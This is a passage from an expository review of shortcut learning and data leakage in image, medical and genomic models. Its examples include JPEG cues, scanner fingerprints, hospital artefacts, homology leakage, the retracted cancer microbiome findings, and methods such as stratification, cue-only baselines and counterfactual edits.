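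Using this design, Stojnić and colleagues found a difference of 2.7 percentage points for compression and 4.2 for resizing in a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The effect was modest, since the network was about 78% accurate overall. Contrastive vision-language encoders, which learn to match images with captions, were the most sensitive group in the earlier study. Encoders from the DINO family, which learn from images alone, were less sensitive.

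To explain this sensitivity, Stojnić and colleagues measured how strongly JPEG settings were linked to ImageNet classes. They used Cramér's V, which is 0 when two properties are unrelated and 1 when one determines the other. The value was 0.047 in the standard version of ImageNet and 0.067 in a larger one, and networks trained on the larger version were more sensitive. This comparison is weak evidence by itself, because the two versions also differ in size and the training methods were not identical.

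Their controlled experiments are more convincing. They assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG settings, then varied the share of its images that used that setting, with random settings for the rest. As the link between class and setting grew stronger, the networks became more sensitive to compression. As is usual with a shortcut, accuracy rose on test images with the same planted link and, once the link was strong, fell on the original test images.

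The networks also became better at encoding resizing, camera manufacturer and aperture (the size of the lens opening), although the team had manipulated only compression. Apparently the networks had learned to respond to fine pixel patterns in general.

Captions can create the same problem as class labels. In LAION, photographs captioned as football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than those of plots of land, presumably because photographers stand far from the players. The team selected three sets of 6.4 million images with strong, natural and weak links between camera settings and caption topics, and trained a network on each in the same way as CLIP. The camera interfered most with object recognition in the network trained on the strongest links, which was also the worst at recognising objects in general.

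These traces are useful for detecting AI-generated images. Networks trained with strong planted JPEG links detected such images somewhat better than the ordinary network, because fine pixel patterns help separate generated images from photographs.

Even two medical imaging machines of the same model can leave different traces in their images. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into tissue, which absorbs the light and gives off sound that the machine turns into an image. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) examined four machines of one model and found differences in noise, laser energy and faulty sensors. Their test on people used images of 295 subjects from two of the machines. About half the subjects had peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the limbs.

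After the team corrected the images for known faults, a network could still identify the machine perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0. (AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) From a patch of 3 by 3 millimetres, about 1% of the image, the network reached an AUROC of 0.98 using all six wavelengths of light and 0.74 using only one.

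They then trained networks to detect the disease while varying the link between machine and diagnosis, which they measured with a correlation $\varphi$ from $-1$ to $1$. If half of the subjects are ill and each machine scans half of them, the share of patients scanned on the machine linked to illness is

$$\frac{1 + |\varphi|}{2}.$$

At $|\varphi| = 0.25$, a rule that looked only at the machine would be right 62.5% of the time. A hospital might not notice such an imbalance, but it was enough to bias the disease classifier. At $|\varphi| = 0.5$, the classifier did well only if the test data had the same link between machine and disease or a stronger one. At $|\varphi| = 1$, it relied completely on the machine. The classifier trained without a link performed about equally well on both machines.

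The disease, with an AUROC of about 0.77, was much harder to detect than the machine, which probably explains why such a weak link between them was enough to create a shortcut. This fits the argument that networks favour available features. But the two machines were slightly different versions of the same machine model, so the experiment may overstate how much identical machines differ. Bender and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with a transformer, so the problem isn't specific to convolutional networks.

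### Traces of hospital routine

The way hospital staff examine or treat a patient can also leave a cue in the image. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues, 2019) describes several early cases, including the network studied by Zech and colleagues in 2018 that predicted pneumonia partly from the hospital. That network also associated portable X-ray machines with pneumonia. Staff often bring these machines to patients who are too ill to leave their beds, so the type of machine is a clue to how ill a patient is, though it shows nothing about the lungs.

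DeGrave and colleagues (2021) found that networks meant to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays relied partly on text markers and image borders. Hospitals label and crop their X-rays differently, so these details can predict the diagnosis if the positive and negative images come mostly from different hospitals.

In pneumothorax, air collects between the lung and the chest wall and can make the lung collapse. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which networks used the drain to identify the condition. Such a network finds patients whom doctors have already diagnosed and treated, but it may miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

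Kelly and colleagues describe a skin cancer classifier that was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, because rulers appeared more often beside cancerous lesions. In another case, surgical markings on the skin raised a classifier's melanoma scores and caused more false alarms.

Drains, rulers and ink usually record a judgement a doctor has already made. Part of the network's accuracy therefore comes from the doctor's skill, which makes these cases similar to data leakage. If a clinic used the network before a doctor had examined the patient, the cue would often be missing.

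### Traits of the patient

Some cues come from the patient's body. Hill and colleagues (2024) showed that networks could predict from knee X-rays whether people drank beer. Beer leaves no known mark on the knee, so there is probably no core feature for a network to learn. Drinking habits vary with sex, age and place, and an X-ray can contain traces of all three, so the networks presumably used some combination of them. If the label had been plausible, such as future joint pain, readers could have mistaken the same result for a medical discovery.

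Sex, age and race may also help a network guess a diagnosis, because many diseases are more common in some groups than in others. Cajas and colleagues tested whether current encoders capture these attributes from chest X-rays. The encoders included RAD-DINO, designed for radiology, and MedSigLIP, a medical vision-language model. The team applied 13 detection methods and counted how many found each attribute.

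Three of these methods always gave a positive result, even on artificial data without any shortcut. Of the other ten, three to five detected sex in each encoder on one X-ray collection, and two or three did on another. Two to four detected age and race. Within each encoder, each method gave the same result for age as for race, which suggests that the thresholds were too coarse to distinguish them.

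This supports the view that current medical encoders carry some demographic information, but most of the usable methods did not detect it. It also does not show whether a diagnosis depends on that information. Testing this would require an experiment like the one with the photoacoustic machines, in which researchers vary the link between attribute and disease and check whether the errors change with it.

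### Cues that people can and cannot see

People can see cues such as backgrounds, rulers, chest drains, text markers, and the source tags on the horse photographs that misled another well-known classifier. Someone who looks through enough images, or at a map of the areas that influenced the prediction, has a reasonable chance of noticing them. Texture is also visible, but it is harder to judge because it lies on the object itself. A map that highlights the elephant's body doesn't show whether the network used the animal's outline or its skin.

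People cannot reliably see a JPEG setting or the noise that remains after a scanner is corrected. The result with tiny photoacoustic patches suggests that these cues may also be spread over the whole image, in which case covering one suspicious area would not remove them. Bender and colleagues mapped the areas that influenced their disease classifiers. When disease was strongly linked with the machine in training, the classifiers focused more on pixels above the skin, where there can be no sign of disease. All the classifiers trained with a link also focused more on noisy areas deep in the tissue, which a doctor might easily accept as plausible.

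To find invisible cues, researchers usually need records of how each image was made, including the machine, hospital and processing settings. These records are often missing. In the version of LAION that Stojnić and colleagues used, only about 40 million of roughly two billion images still had the tags that cameras add to image files.

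## Which shortcuts do genomic models use?

A person reading a thousand letters of DNA cannot tell which family, laboratory or species they came from. Like an image's JPEG settings, and unlike the grass behind a cow, such cues are invisible to people. Researchers have found them mainly through experiments in which they withheld information from a model, changed its test set, or trained it on data that contained nothing to learn.

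Some of these cues are shortcuts in the strict sense, because they are still present when the model is used, and others are leakage.

### Relatedness in plant breeding

Plant breeders use genomic prediction to estimate a trait, such as yield, from a plant's genetic markers. Neural networks rarely do this better than GBLUP, a much simpler linear method. Many researchers expected networks to do well because they can learn interactions, in which the effect of one marker depends on the value of another. Networks may have little advantage because high-yielding plants tend to be related, so a model can predict a plant's yield from its relatives' yields without learning what any marker does.

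Ubbens, Parkin and colleagues (2021), in *Deep neural networks for genomic prediction do not estimate marker effects*, tested this idea with a network that never received the marker values. Their method works as follows:

1. Take a plant whose trait the model should predict (the query) and a training plant whose trait is known (the reference).
2. Compare the two plants at every marker, and write 1 where they match and 0 where they differ.
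3. Feed this string of ones and zeros to a small convolutional network, which reduces it to a single number.
4. Give that number and the reference plant's trait value to a second small network, which predicts the query plant's trait.
5. Repeat this with every training plant as the reference, and average the predictions.

For example, suppose each marker is 0, 1 or 2, the number of copies of one variant that the plant carries. If the query is 0 2 2 0 1 and the reference is 0 2 0 0 2, the network receives 1 1 0 1 0. Swapping every 0 and 2 in both plants produces the same string, so the string does not identify which variant either plant has.

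Ubbens and colleagues compared this "obscured" model with the same convolutional network trained as usual on the marker values, using two sets of lentils, one of wheat and one of *Brassica carinata*, a relative of mustard. Each set had 230 to 2,536 plants and 17,000 to 39,000 markers. The obscured model was not significantly worse on any set. GBLUP and two other networks performed about as well, and only LASSO, another linear method, did slightly worse on two of the sets.

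The performance measure was the correlation $r$ between predicted and actual traits, which is noisy in small samples. If the predictions were unrelated to the traits, $r$ would vary around zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{N-1}$ for $N$ test plants. That standard deviation is 0.15 for the smallest lentil set, which had about 46 plants per test, and 0.05 for wheat. The two large sets are therefore much better evidence that hiding the marker values made no difference.

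Like a cue-only baseline, this experiment gives only indirect evidence of what an ordinary network relies on. The obscured model also still receives the positions of the matches, so it could learn more than overall relatedness, for example that a match near an important gene matters more than a match elsewhere.

There is a mathematical difficulty too. Let $X$ be the table of markers, with one row per plant, let $y$ be the traits, and let $\lambda$ set how strongly the model shrinks its estimates. Then

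$$X(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y \;=\; XX^\top(XX^\top+\lambda I)^{-1}y.$$

The left side estimates an effect for each marker and sums them. The right side, GBLUP, combines the traits of the training plants according to their relatedness, $XX^\top$. The predictions are identical, so estimating marker effects and using relatedness are equally accurate in a linear model. The experiment is good evidence that these networks gained nothing from learning interactions between particular variants, but the paper's title claims more than that.

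Ubbens and colleagues explain the result as shortcut learning. Relatives share long stretches of DNA, whereas a single variant that affects the trait gives only a weak and noisy training signal. This fits Hermann and colleagues' account of availability. Ubbens and colleagues also cite an earlier simulation study in which networks slightly outperformed GBLUP when 100 variants controlled the trait, but did slightly worse with 1,000. So networks may benefit from interactions in some cases, although Ubbens and colleagues point out that this advantage rarely appears in real data.

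Relatedness is a good guide when a breeder wants to choose among plants from the same families, but it is a shortcut when the breeder wants to predict yields in a new family or find out which genes affect yield. The random splits in this study put relatives in both the training and test sets, so the study could not measure how much accuracy the networks would lose in a new family.

### Lineages of bacteria

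A similar problem can arise when a model uses a bacterium's genome to predict whether an antibiotic will kill it. Resistance may come from a single gene or mutation, but bacteria reproduce by copying their whole genome, so members of a lineage (the descendants of one ancestor) share many other variants. If a lineage is mostly resistant, any of these variants will predict resistance.

Suppose a collection has 100 bacteria from lineage A, 90 of them resistant, and 100 from lineage B, 10 of them resistant. A rule that labels every bacterium in lineage A resistant and every one in lineage B susceptible is right for 180 of the 200, or 90%. But the rule cannot distinguish resistant bacteria from susceptible ones within either lineage, and it misses all 10 resistant bacteria in lineage B, which could be the first sign that resistance is spreading to a new lineage.

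Lineage is a shortcut in the strict sense because a new sample also belongs to a lineage, and its link with resistance can change when bacteria acquire or lose a resistance gene. The numbers are invented. The loss for a real model would depend on how much it had learned about the resistance genes themselves.

### Related sequences in training and test sets

Developers of sequence-to-function models often train on some chromosomes and test on others. This keeps neighbouring stretches of DNA on the same side of the split, but homologous sequences can end up on both sides, since copies of an ancient sequence may lie on several chromosomes. A model can therefore score well by memorising training sequences that are homologous to the test sequences.

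*The evaluation crisis in artificial intelligence‐driven computational biology* (Khang, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes this as part of a wider "doppelgänger" problem, in which test examples are near-duplicates of training examples. The problem also affects images. The paper mentions a model that predicted lung cancer mutations from tissue slides, and later analyses suggested that confounders or duplicated samples might explain some of its success.

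*Detecting and avoiding homology-based data leakage in genome-trained sequence models* (Rafi et al., 2025) examines this leakage in models that predict human gene expression and introduces hashFrag, a program that finds related sequences. hashFrag uses BLAST, a standard search tool, to find pairs of sequences that resemble each other, then scores how well each pair aligns. The suggested cut-off is 60, based on the scores of randomly shuffled sequences, which resemble each other only by chance. Developers can use hashFrag to remove related sequences from an existing test set, sort the test set by degree of relatedness, or create a new split that keeps related sequences on the same side.

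Rafi (2025) reports that test sequences resembling training sequences inflated the scores of every model tested. Models trained on the stricter hashFrag splits also outperformed those trained on chromosome splits. The second result is more surprising because a stricter split gives a model no new information. Rafi attributes it to better validation data, the held-back examples that developers use to choose settings and decide when to stop training. If the validation data include relatives of the training sequences, developers may choose a model that memorises well.

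The size of the inflation depends on how many test sequences have relatives in the training set. Khang and colleagues illustrate this with invented results for two methods:

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy examples | 855 of 900 (95%) | 99 of 100 (99%) |
| Hard examples | 50 of 100 (50%) | 540 of 900 (60%) |
| All examples | 90.5% | 63.9% |

Method B is better on both easy and hard examples, but method A looks far better overall because most of its test examples were easy. In a real case from protein research, a model called DeepFam classified proteins well when they closely resembled its training proteins, but its performance collapsed on distant members of the same families.

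*mRNABench* (Shi, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) compared splitting data on messenger RNA, which carries instructions for making proteins, by chromosome, by similarity in short letter patterns, and by shared ancestry (homology). No single method lowered scores on all tasks. The homology split is the strictest test of the three because it keeps known related genes together, including genes linked only through a third gene. It can also leave the training set less varied, so a lower score may partly reflect the model having less to learn from.

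Any such filter also needs a definition of "related". *Predicting dynamic expression patterns in budding yeast* (2025) describes a fungal DNA model whose developers removed a training sequence if at least 5% of its bases matched a validation or test sequence and at least 30% of the bases in the aligned stretch matched. For example, they would remove a 1,000-base training sequence with 60 matches in a 150-base aligned stretch, because 6% of the whole sequence and 40% of the stretch would match.

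Related sequences often have similar functions, so it is sensible to predict a sequence's function from a relative in the training data, even though this is leakage. But the resulting score is not evidence that the model can also predict the activity of sequences unlike any in its training data.

### Gene identity in variant classification

A missense variant changes one building block of a protein. Some cause disease and many are harmless, so developers train classifiers on expert-labelled variants to tell them apart. In 2015, Grimm and colleagues identified two kinds of circularity that inflate the classifiers' scores. *Enhancing missense variant pathogenicity prediction with protein language models using VariPred* explains both. In type 1, the same variant is in both the training set and the test set. In type 2, the two sets contain different variants from the same genes.

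Type 2 is especially serious when all the labelled variants in a gene have the same label. In this invented example, a rule gives each test variant the label that its gene's variants had in training.

| Gene | Training variants | Test variants | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 harmful | 2 harmful | 2 of 2 |
| B | 8 harmless | 2 harmless | 2 of 2 |
| C | 8 harmful | 2 harmful | 2 of 2 |

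The rule scores 100% without using any information about the variants. If each gene had one harmful and one harmless variant in the test set, the rule would score 50%. Researchers can test whether a classifier relies on this shortcut by comparing its accuracy on "pure" genes, like these three, with its accuracy on "mixed" genes, which have both kinds of variant. The VariPred paper uses two public data sets for this comparison, following Grimm and colleagues.

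The comparison can be hard to interpret. *Predicting deleterious missense genetic variants via integrative supervised nonnegative matrix tri-factorization* tested two versions of a classifier. Specificity, the share of harmless variants labelled correctly, was 0.67 and 0.72 on mixed genes but 0.90 for both versions on pure genes. Sensitivity, the share of harmful variants labelled correctly, was considerably lower on pure genes. The researchers concluded from this drop that their method did not suffer from type 2 circularity. Their argument is not convincing, because recognising harmless genes would also raise specificity on pure genes. But the classifier may just have labelled more variants harmless on pure genes, which would explain both changes.

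*A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Performance of Prediction Algorithms* tested seven classifiers on data with and without type 1 circularity. All seven scored notably higher with it, and their ranking changed, so a doctor or laboratory choosing a classifier by its published score could pick the wrong one.

Removing known training variants does not make a test set fully independent of the classifiers it evaluates. *Critical assessment of missense variant effect predictors on disease-relevant variant data* (2025), which reports on a community competition, excluded variants that already had disease labels in three major databases before the competition closed. Some of the remaining variants might still have appeared in the literature or in smaller databases. Experts may also consult a classifier when they label a new variant. If its prediction influences the label, a later test on that variant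 will partly compare the classifier with itself.

Type 1 circularity is leakage. In type 2, gene identity is a shortcut in the strict sense, because a model can also use it to classify new variants. But the usual label for a gene's variants doesn't distinguish the harmful ones from the harmless ones. Gene identity can be relevant, since damage to some genes is more serious than damage to others, but it is of little use when a doctor already suspects a particular gene and needs to know whether the patient's variant in it is the cause.

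### GC content and badly chosen negatives

A classifier that recognises regulatory DNA needs non-regulatory DNA as negative examples. It can use any difference between these and the positive examples as a cue. *The impact of different negative training data on regulatory sequence predictions* (Krützfeldt, Schubach and Kircher, 2020) compared two common ways of choosing negatives. The positives were 300-base stretches of open DNA from seven experiments on five human cell lines.

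For one set of negatives, they chose stretches from elsewhere in the genome with similar GC content. For the other, they shuffled each positive sequence while preserving how often each pair of neighbouring letters occurs (AACATA and ATACAA, for instance, contain the same five pairs). They then trained classifiers on each set and tested them on a chromosome excluded from training. The table gives the average AUROC of one type of classifier, which compares short letter patterns with gaps in them.

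| Negatives in training | Tested with the same kind of negatives | Tested with the other kind |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| From the genome | 0.90 | 0.83 |

The classifiers trained with shuffled negatives scored highest when tested on the same kind of negatives, but were only moderately better than chance at distinguishing open DNA from other real DNA. Shuffling produces letter combinations that are rare in the human genome, and Krützfeldt and colleagues suggest that the classifiers had learned to recognise shuffled sequences by these combinations. Convolutional networks behaved similarly. On the harder task of predicting whether DNA was open only in one particular cell line, networks trained with genomic negatives had an AUROC almost 7 points higher than networks trained with shuffled ones.

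Even negatives taken from real DNA can be flawed. Krützfeldt and colleagues limited the difference in average GC content between negatives and positives to 2, 5 or 10 percentage points. The choice of limit made little difference in the tests on open DNA. But when they compared the classifiers' scores with measured activity in liver cells, the loosest limit gave the best results, which suggested that the classifiers were using GC content.

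Further checks supported this. Even the strictest setting left some positives with very high GC content without matching negatives. In an earlier study of the same liver data, GC content alone had a rank correlation of 0.24 with activity, while the best classifiers in the new study reached only about 0.30. GC content is therefore a strong cue-only baseline, although the comparison doesn't show how much of each classifier's performance came from it.

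GC content may also be part of the core feature, at least for regulatory regions at the starts of genes. Krützfeldt and colleagues therefore recommend better matching but warn that perfect matching could remove useful biological information along with the bias. In human regulatory DNA, GC content is a shortcut only to the extent that differences in GC content between positives and negatives come from the choice of negatives or from the laboratory method.

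Repeats, sequences that occur many times in the genome, pose a similar problem. Sequencing machines read DNA in short fragments, which makes it hard to tell which copy of a repeat a fragment came from. An experiment may therefore miss open regions in repeats. If the negatives contained more repeats than the positives, a classifier could treat the absence of repeats as a sign of open DNA. Krützfeldt and colleagues avoided this by requiring the same share of repeats in the positives and negatives.

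General-purpose language models can use GC content too. In *GenomeQA*, Long, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave six such models 5,200 questions about raw DNA sequences. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, correctly answered 66% of the two-choice and 61% of the four-choice questions. The team examined 200 of its errors and attributed 32% to relying too much on the overall mix of letters. In one case, the model mistook a virus for a prokaryote (the group that includes bacteria) because the virus's GC content was high, ignoring the arrangement of its genes.

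The model wrote that such high GC content was typical of a certain group of bacteria, but none of the three bacterial species in the benchmark belongs to that group. The model probably learned this shortcut from general text about biology rather than from a pattern in the benchmark's labels.

The 32% may be unreliable because the team classified errors from the model's explanations, which may not describe how it reached its answers. The instructions to every model also listed GC content among the features to consider. However, on two-choice questions about splice sites, the places where cells cut RNA, all six models scored between 48% and 54%, about what guessing would give. GC content could not help with many of the false examples, which were shuffled sequences with the same letter pairs as real ones. The task may also have been harder for other reasons.

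### Cancer labels created by preprocessing

In 2020, Poore and colleagues reported that traces of microbes in tumours and blood could distinguish types of cancer. In 17,625 samples from The Cancer Genome Atlas, they found a distinctive microbial signature for 32 of 33 cancers. Most of their classifiers were between 95% and 100% accurate. Gihawi, Ge and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (2023) and found two serious errors.

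The first was in how the original team counted microbes. They started with DNA fragments that had not matched the human genome in an initial search, but millions of these were human. They compared the fragments with a database of microbial genomes, many of which were unfinished drafts that contained stray human DNA. The database did not include the human genome, so human fragments could match only these drafts. The original counts averaged 560,000 *Streptococcus* fragments per bladder cancer sample, compared with 36 in the counts by Gihawi and colleagues.

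The other error arose during normalisation, when the original team adjusted the counts to remove batch effects. This adjustment gave different values to samples from different cancers even when their original counts were the same. For example, the virus *Hepandensovirus* had a count of zero in all but one of the 17,625 samples. After normalisation, 71 of the 79 samples of one adrenal cancer had exactly the same value, 3.078874655. Only 77 other samples had a value that low. A simple rule based on this number would find 90% of the adrenal cancers and wrongly include fewer than 0.5% of the other samples.

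To find out how much this mattered, Gihawi and colleagues selected 12,803 tumours and 66 groups of microbes for which every original count was zero, so no classifier could learn anything from the counts. They replaced the zeros with the normalised values and ran the original team's code. Across 32 cancers, the median sensitivity was 0.94 and the median specificity was 0.90. The two figures should add up to about 1 for a classifier with no information. The new classifiers were at least as accurate as the originals for 14 of the cancers.

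This is very strong evidence that normalisation alone could produce the high scores. Gihawi and colleagues did not find the exact mistake, but they suggest that information about the cancer types leaked into the data when the original team used labels to guide the adjustment. If a procedure added 0.1 to every sample of one cancer and 0.2 to every sample of another, even samples with no microbes would differ between the two cancers, and a classifier could use that difference to identify the cancer. Splitting the data into training and test sets afterwards wouldn't help, because both sets would already contain the difference.

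The journal retracted the original paper in 2024, and a later paper that built on it was retracted in 2025, according to the review *Interkingdom microbiome physiology in colorectal cancer* (2026). *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples* recounted the microbes in 5,734 samples from 25 types of cancer and again found that many of the original counts were over 1,000 times too high. More than a dozen other studies had used the flawed data.

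The original team defended its broader conclusion in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (2024), citing support from an independent set of samples from which researchers had carefully removed contamination. Cancers may well differ in their microbes, and some bacteria and viruses do cause cancer. But this evidence does not validate the 2020 classifiers, which could have scored just as well with no microbes in the samples. Their flaw is leakage rather than a shortcut in the strict sense, because the data were adjusted using diagnoses, which new patients do not yet have.

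### The shift that altered cells share

Biologists can perturb a cell by switching a gene off or making it more active, then measure how the activity of all the other genes changes. They cannot test every gene and combination of genes, so they want models to predict the effects of untested perturbations. *Systema* (Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues, 2025) compared three such models with a simple baseline on ten data sets. For every new perturbation, the baseline predicts the average of all the perturbed cells in the training set.

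Models are usually scored by the correlation between predicted and measured changes relative to untreated control cells. Across all genes, the baseline beat all three models on every single-gene perturbation data set. On the 20 genes that changed most, it was as good or better except in the three data sets from one source, where scGPT did best. CPA could not predict the effects of untested genes, so its low scores are less surprising than those of scGPT and GEARS, which were designed to do so.

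The baseline scores well because many perturbations change cells in similar ways. In some data sets, most of the perturbed genes have related functions. In others, damaged cells respond in a similar way, such as by ceasing to divide. In one data set, 46% of the perturbed cells were in the resting and growth phase before DNA copying, compared with 25% of the controls. A model can predict this shared shift without learning what any particular gene does.

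A little geometry shows how much this can raise a score. Treat each change as an arrow with one direction for every gene. Suppose that the arrow for a perturbation is the sum of a shared part $s$ and a specific part $d$ at right angles to it. The cosine similarity between the full arrow and the shared part, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles, is

$$\cos\theta = \frac{|s|}{\sqrt{|s|^2+|d|^2}}.$$

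If the shared part is twice as long as the specific part, predicting only the shared part gives a similarity of 0.89. Correlation can be just as misleading, because it is the same measure after subtracting each arrow's average. In real data, the average similarity between individual changes and the shared shift ranged from 0.32 in one large data set to 0.76 in a smaller, widely used one.

The models also scored higher on data sets with a larger shared shift. Across the ten data sets, the correlation between score and shift size was 0.91 for scGPT and 0.95 for GEARS. The models' predictions also resembled each other and the baseline's. More direct evidence came from the data set in which many perturbed cells had stopped dividing. When Viñas Torné and colleagues removed some of these cells so that the perturbed and control cells were in similar phases of the cell cycle, the models' scores fell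 significantly.

They then measured changes relative to the average perturbed cell instead of the control cells, which removes most of the shared shift from the score. All the methods now had low scores on untested single genes, with scGPT slightly ahead. scGPT had learned some specific effects, especially for genes involved in basic processes such as making proteins. It could also identify perturbations that make chromosomes unstable, with an AUROC of 0.73, while the other methods were not substantially better than chance.

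The shared shift reflects real cell responses, stress and halted division, rather than measurement error. It isn't leakage either, because the models had no data on the test perturbations during training. It is the right answer for a biologist who only wants to know how a typical perturbed cell differs from an untreated one. But it is a shortcut if the biologist wants to choose which gene to alter, because the prediction is the same for every gene.

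## How do you test whether a model relies on a suspected shortcut?

A model relies on a cue if changing that cue, and nothing else, would change its predictions. Researchers can test this directly when they can edit the cue, as with the background of a photograph, but not when it is a tumour's grade or a plant's ancestry. So they also compare the model's scores within subgroups, build predictors from the cue alone, and look for information about the cue inside the network. This last kind of evidence is the easiest to misread, because a network can contain information that doesn't affect its predictions.

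### Holding the confounder fixed

To stratify a test, researchers split the examples by the suspected confounder and measure the model's performance in each subgroup. For example, a model that predicts a mutation from a tissue slide might rely on the tumour's grade, a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the cells look, if high-grade tumours carry the mutation more often. If the model has only learned to recognise grade, it can't tell mutated from unmutated tumours of the same grade.

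Such a model can still score well overall. Suppose that 70 of 100 high-grade tumours carry the mutation, but only 20 of 100 low-grade ones, and that the model gives every high-grade tumour one score and every low-grade tumour a lower one. If we pair each mutated tumour with each unmutated one, the mutated tumour scores higher in (70/90) × (80/110) = 56.6% of the pairs, and 37.4% are ties, which count half:

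$$\text{AUROC} = 0.566 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.374) = 0.753.$$

Within either grade, every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5.

Dawood, Branson and colleagues (2026), in *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, stratified models of this kind. They used data from 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer. A biomarker here is a measurable property of a tumour, such as a mutation, that can help doctors choose a treatment. The procedure was roughly this:

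1. Find biomarkers and clinical features that occur together more or less often than chance would predict.
2. Train a model to predict one biomarker from the slides.
3. Split the test patients by a linked feature, such as grade or another biomarker, and calculate the AUROC in each subgroup.
4. Use a permutation test, which compares the result with what random reshuffling of the data would give, to check that the change isn't just noise.

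Accuracy varied substantially between subgroups. Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File* (2026) contains the team's figures for endometrial cancer mutations in TP53, a gene that helps stop damaged cells from multiplying. Both models in the table use slide features from TITAN, a network pretrained on 330,000 slides. The team developed the models on The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA) and tested them again on a separate collection, CPTAC.

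| Model | Collection | AUROC, all tumours | AUROC, high-grade only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts TP53 only | TCGA | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Predicts TP53 only | CPTAC | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Predicts several biomarkers | TCGA | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Predicts several biomarkers | CPTAC | 0.74 | 0.60 |

Both models did worse among high-grade tumours, which suggests that grade accounted for part of their overall scores. It can't account for all of them, because an AUROC of 0.77 among high-grade tumours in TCGA means that the models also relied on something else correlated with the mutation. That signal was less predictive in CPTAC, where the scores for high-grade tumours were much lower.

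Another TP53 model had an AUROC of 0.70 on high-grade tumours in TCGA but 0.36 in CPTAC, which is worse than guessing. The team attributes this to the mutation being more common in high-grade tumours in TCGA but less common in them in CPTAC. That explanation seems incomplete, because the AUROC within one grade doesn't depend on how common the mutation is there. Either the mutation's correlation with some other cue that varies among high-grade tumours had reversed, or the subgroup was too small to give a reliable figure.

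A drop in performance within subgroups doesn't prove that a model relies on a shortcut, because the cases in a subgroup may be harder. The team tested another possible explanation, differences in patients' backgrounds, by repeating the grade analysis on 717 White patients with breast cancer. The AUROC for the oestrogen receptor, a protein used to guide hormone treatment, still fell from 0.85 overall to 0.66 among grade 1 tumours.

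A harder objection is that the confounder may be a visible effect of the core feature. The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026) describes the ideal model as one that uses only the biomarker's own effects on tissue. If TP53 mutations make tumours more abnormal, high grade is one of those effects, and holding grade fixed removes some of the real signal.

This objection is weaker when doctors need to tell two linked biomarkers apart. In colorectal cancer, mutations of the gene BRAF often occur together with microsatellite instability, a fault in DNA repair that leaves many errors in repetitive DNA. Models that predicted one did worse when the team tested them separately on tumours with and without the other. Doctors use immunotherapy for tumours with the repair fault and, for tumours with a common BRAF mutation, drugs that block the altered protein. A model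 that confuses the two biomarkers could have a high overall AUROC and still lead doctors to choose the wrong drug.

Stratification can also test models trained on DNA. Some regulatory regions are open in nearly every cell type, so a model can often predict that a region is open in liver cells without recognising anything specific to the liver. Kathail and colleagues (2024) therefore grouped open regions by how specific they were to particular cell types, and found that two large sequence-to-function models, Enformer and Sei, were less accurate in the cell-type-specific regions.

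We would expect this if the models relied on general signs of openness. But a model that predicts many cell types also has less to learn from a region that is open in only one of them. Kathail and colleagues found that models with more capacity for cell-type-specific patterns could do better in these regions, so some of the weakness may be ordinary underfitting.

### Predicting from the cue alone

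A cue-only baseline, which predicts the label from the suspected cue alone, is often the easiest test to run because it needs only the model's score on the same test set, not access to the model. For the cancer slides, the cue is the pathologist's grade. The University of Warwick's press release on the work, *AI cancer tools risk "shortcut learning" rather than detecting true biology*, reports scores of just over 80% for the deep learning systems on certain tasks and about 75% for grade alone. A hospital already has the grade, so the systems would add about five percentage points on these tasks.

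Like any cue-only baseline result, the small gap doesn't show that the systems use grade. The baseline and subgroup results are more convincing together because grade alone could have produced most of the score, and the score fell when grade was held fixed.

In genomics, an average is sometimes a good baseline. Schreiber and colleagues (2020) examined models that predict activity in a new cell type at genes or other positions that were also in the training data. Such a model can memorise how active each position usually is. The baseline for this shortcut predicts that each position's activity in the new cell type will equal its average across the training cell types.

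Suppose four genes have average activities of 10, 6, 2 and 0 in the training cell types and actual activities of 9, 7, 1 and 1 in a new one. A baseline that predicts the training averages has a correlation of 0.97 with the actual activities, although it uses no information about the new cell type. Scoring each gene separately across several new cell types would reveal this weakness, because the baseline predicts the same value for a gene in every cell type and so can't predict how its activity varies between them. The average over perturbed cells, which beat most of the specialised models in the previous section, is the same kind of baseline.

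Withholding the input is another way to build a cue-only baseline. Ubbens and colleagues hid the marker values from their plant model and left only the matches between plants. Asadi and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models questions about medical images without showing them the images, and the models still scored highly. The wording of a question can help a great deal. "Which lung contains the fluid?" implies that there is fluid, and a model trained on many medical texts may also have learned which side is more common.

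If a model scores well without the images, the benchmark is flawed, because it can't be measuring only how well a model reads images. The model might still use an image when it gets one. To find out, a researcher could pair each question with another patient's image and check whether the answer changes when it should.

### Editing the cue

Swapping the image is a counterfactual test: the researcher changes only the suspected cue and compares the model's outputs before and after. This is the most direct test of reliance, because a model relies on a cue if changing that cue alone changes its output. Its weakness is that a careless edit also changes other things.

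Suspected shortcuts are easy to edit in artificial data. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) used images in which the evidence from the object and from the shortcut could vary separately. A ResNet-18 mostly followed the object when the background or colour was only weakly linked to the label in training, and mostly followed the shortcut when the link was strong.

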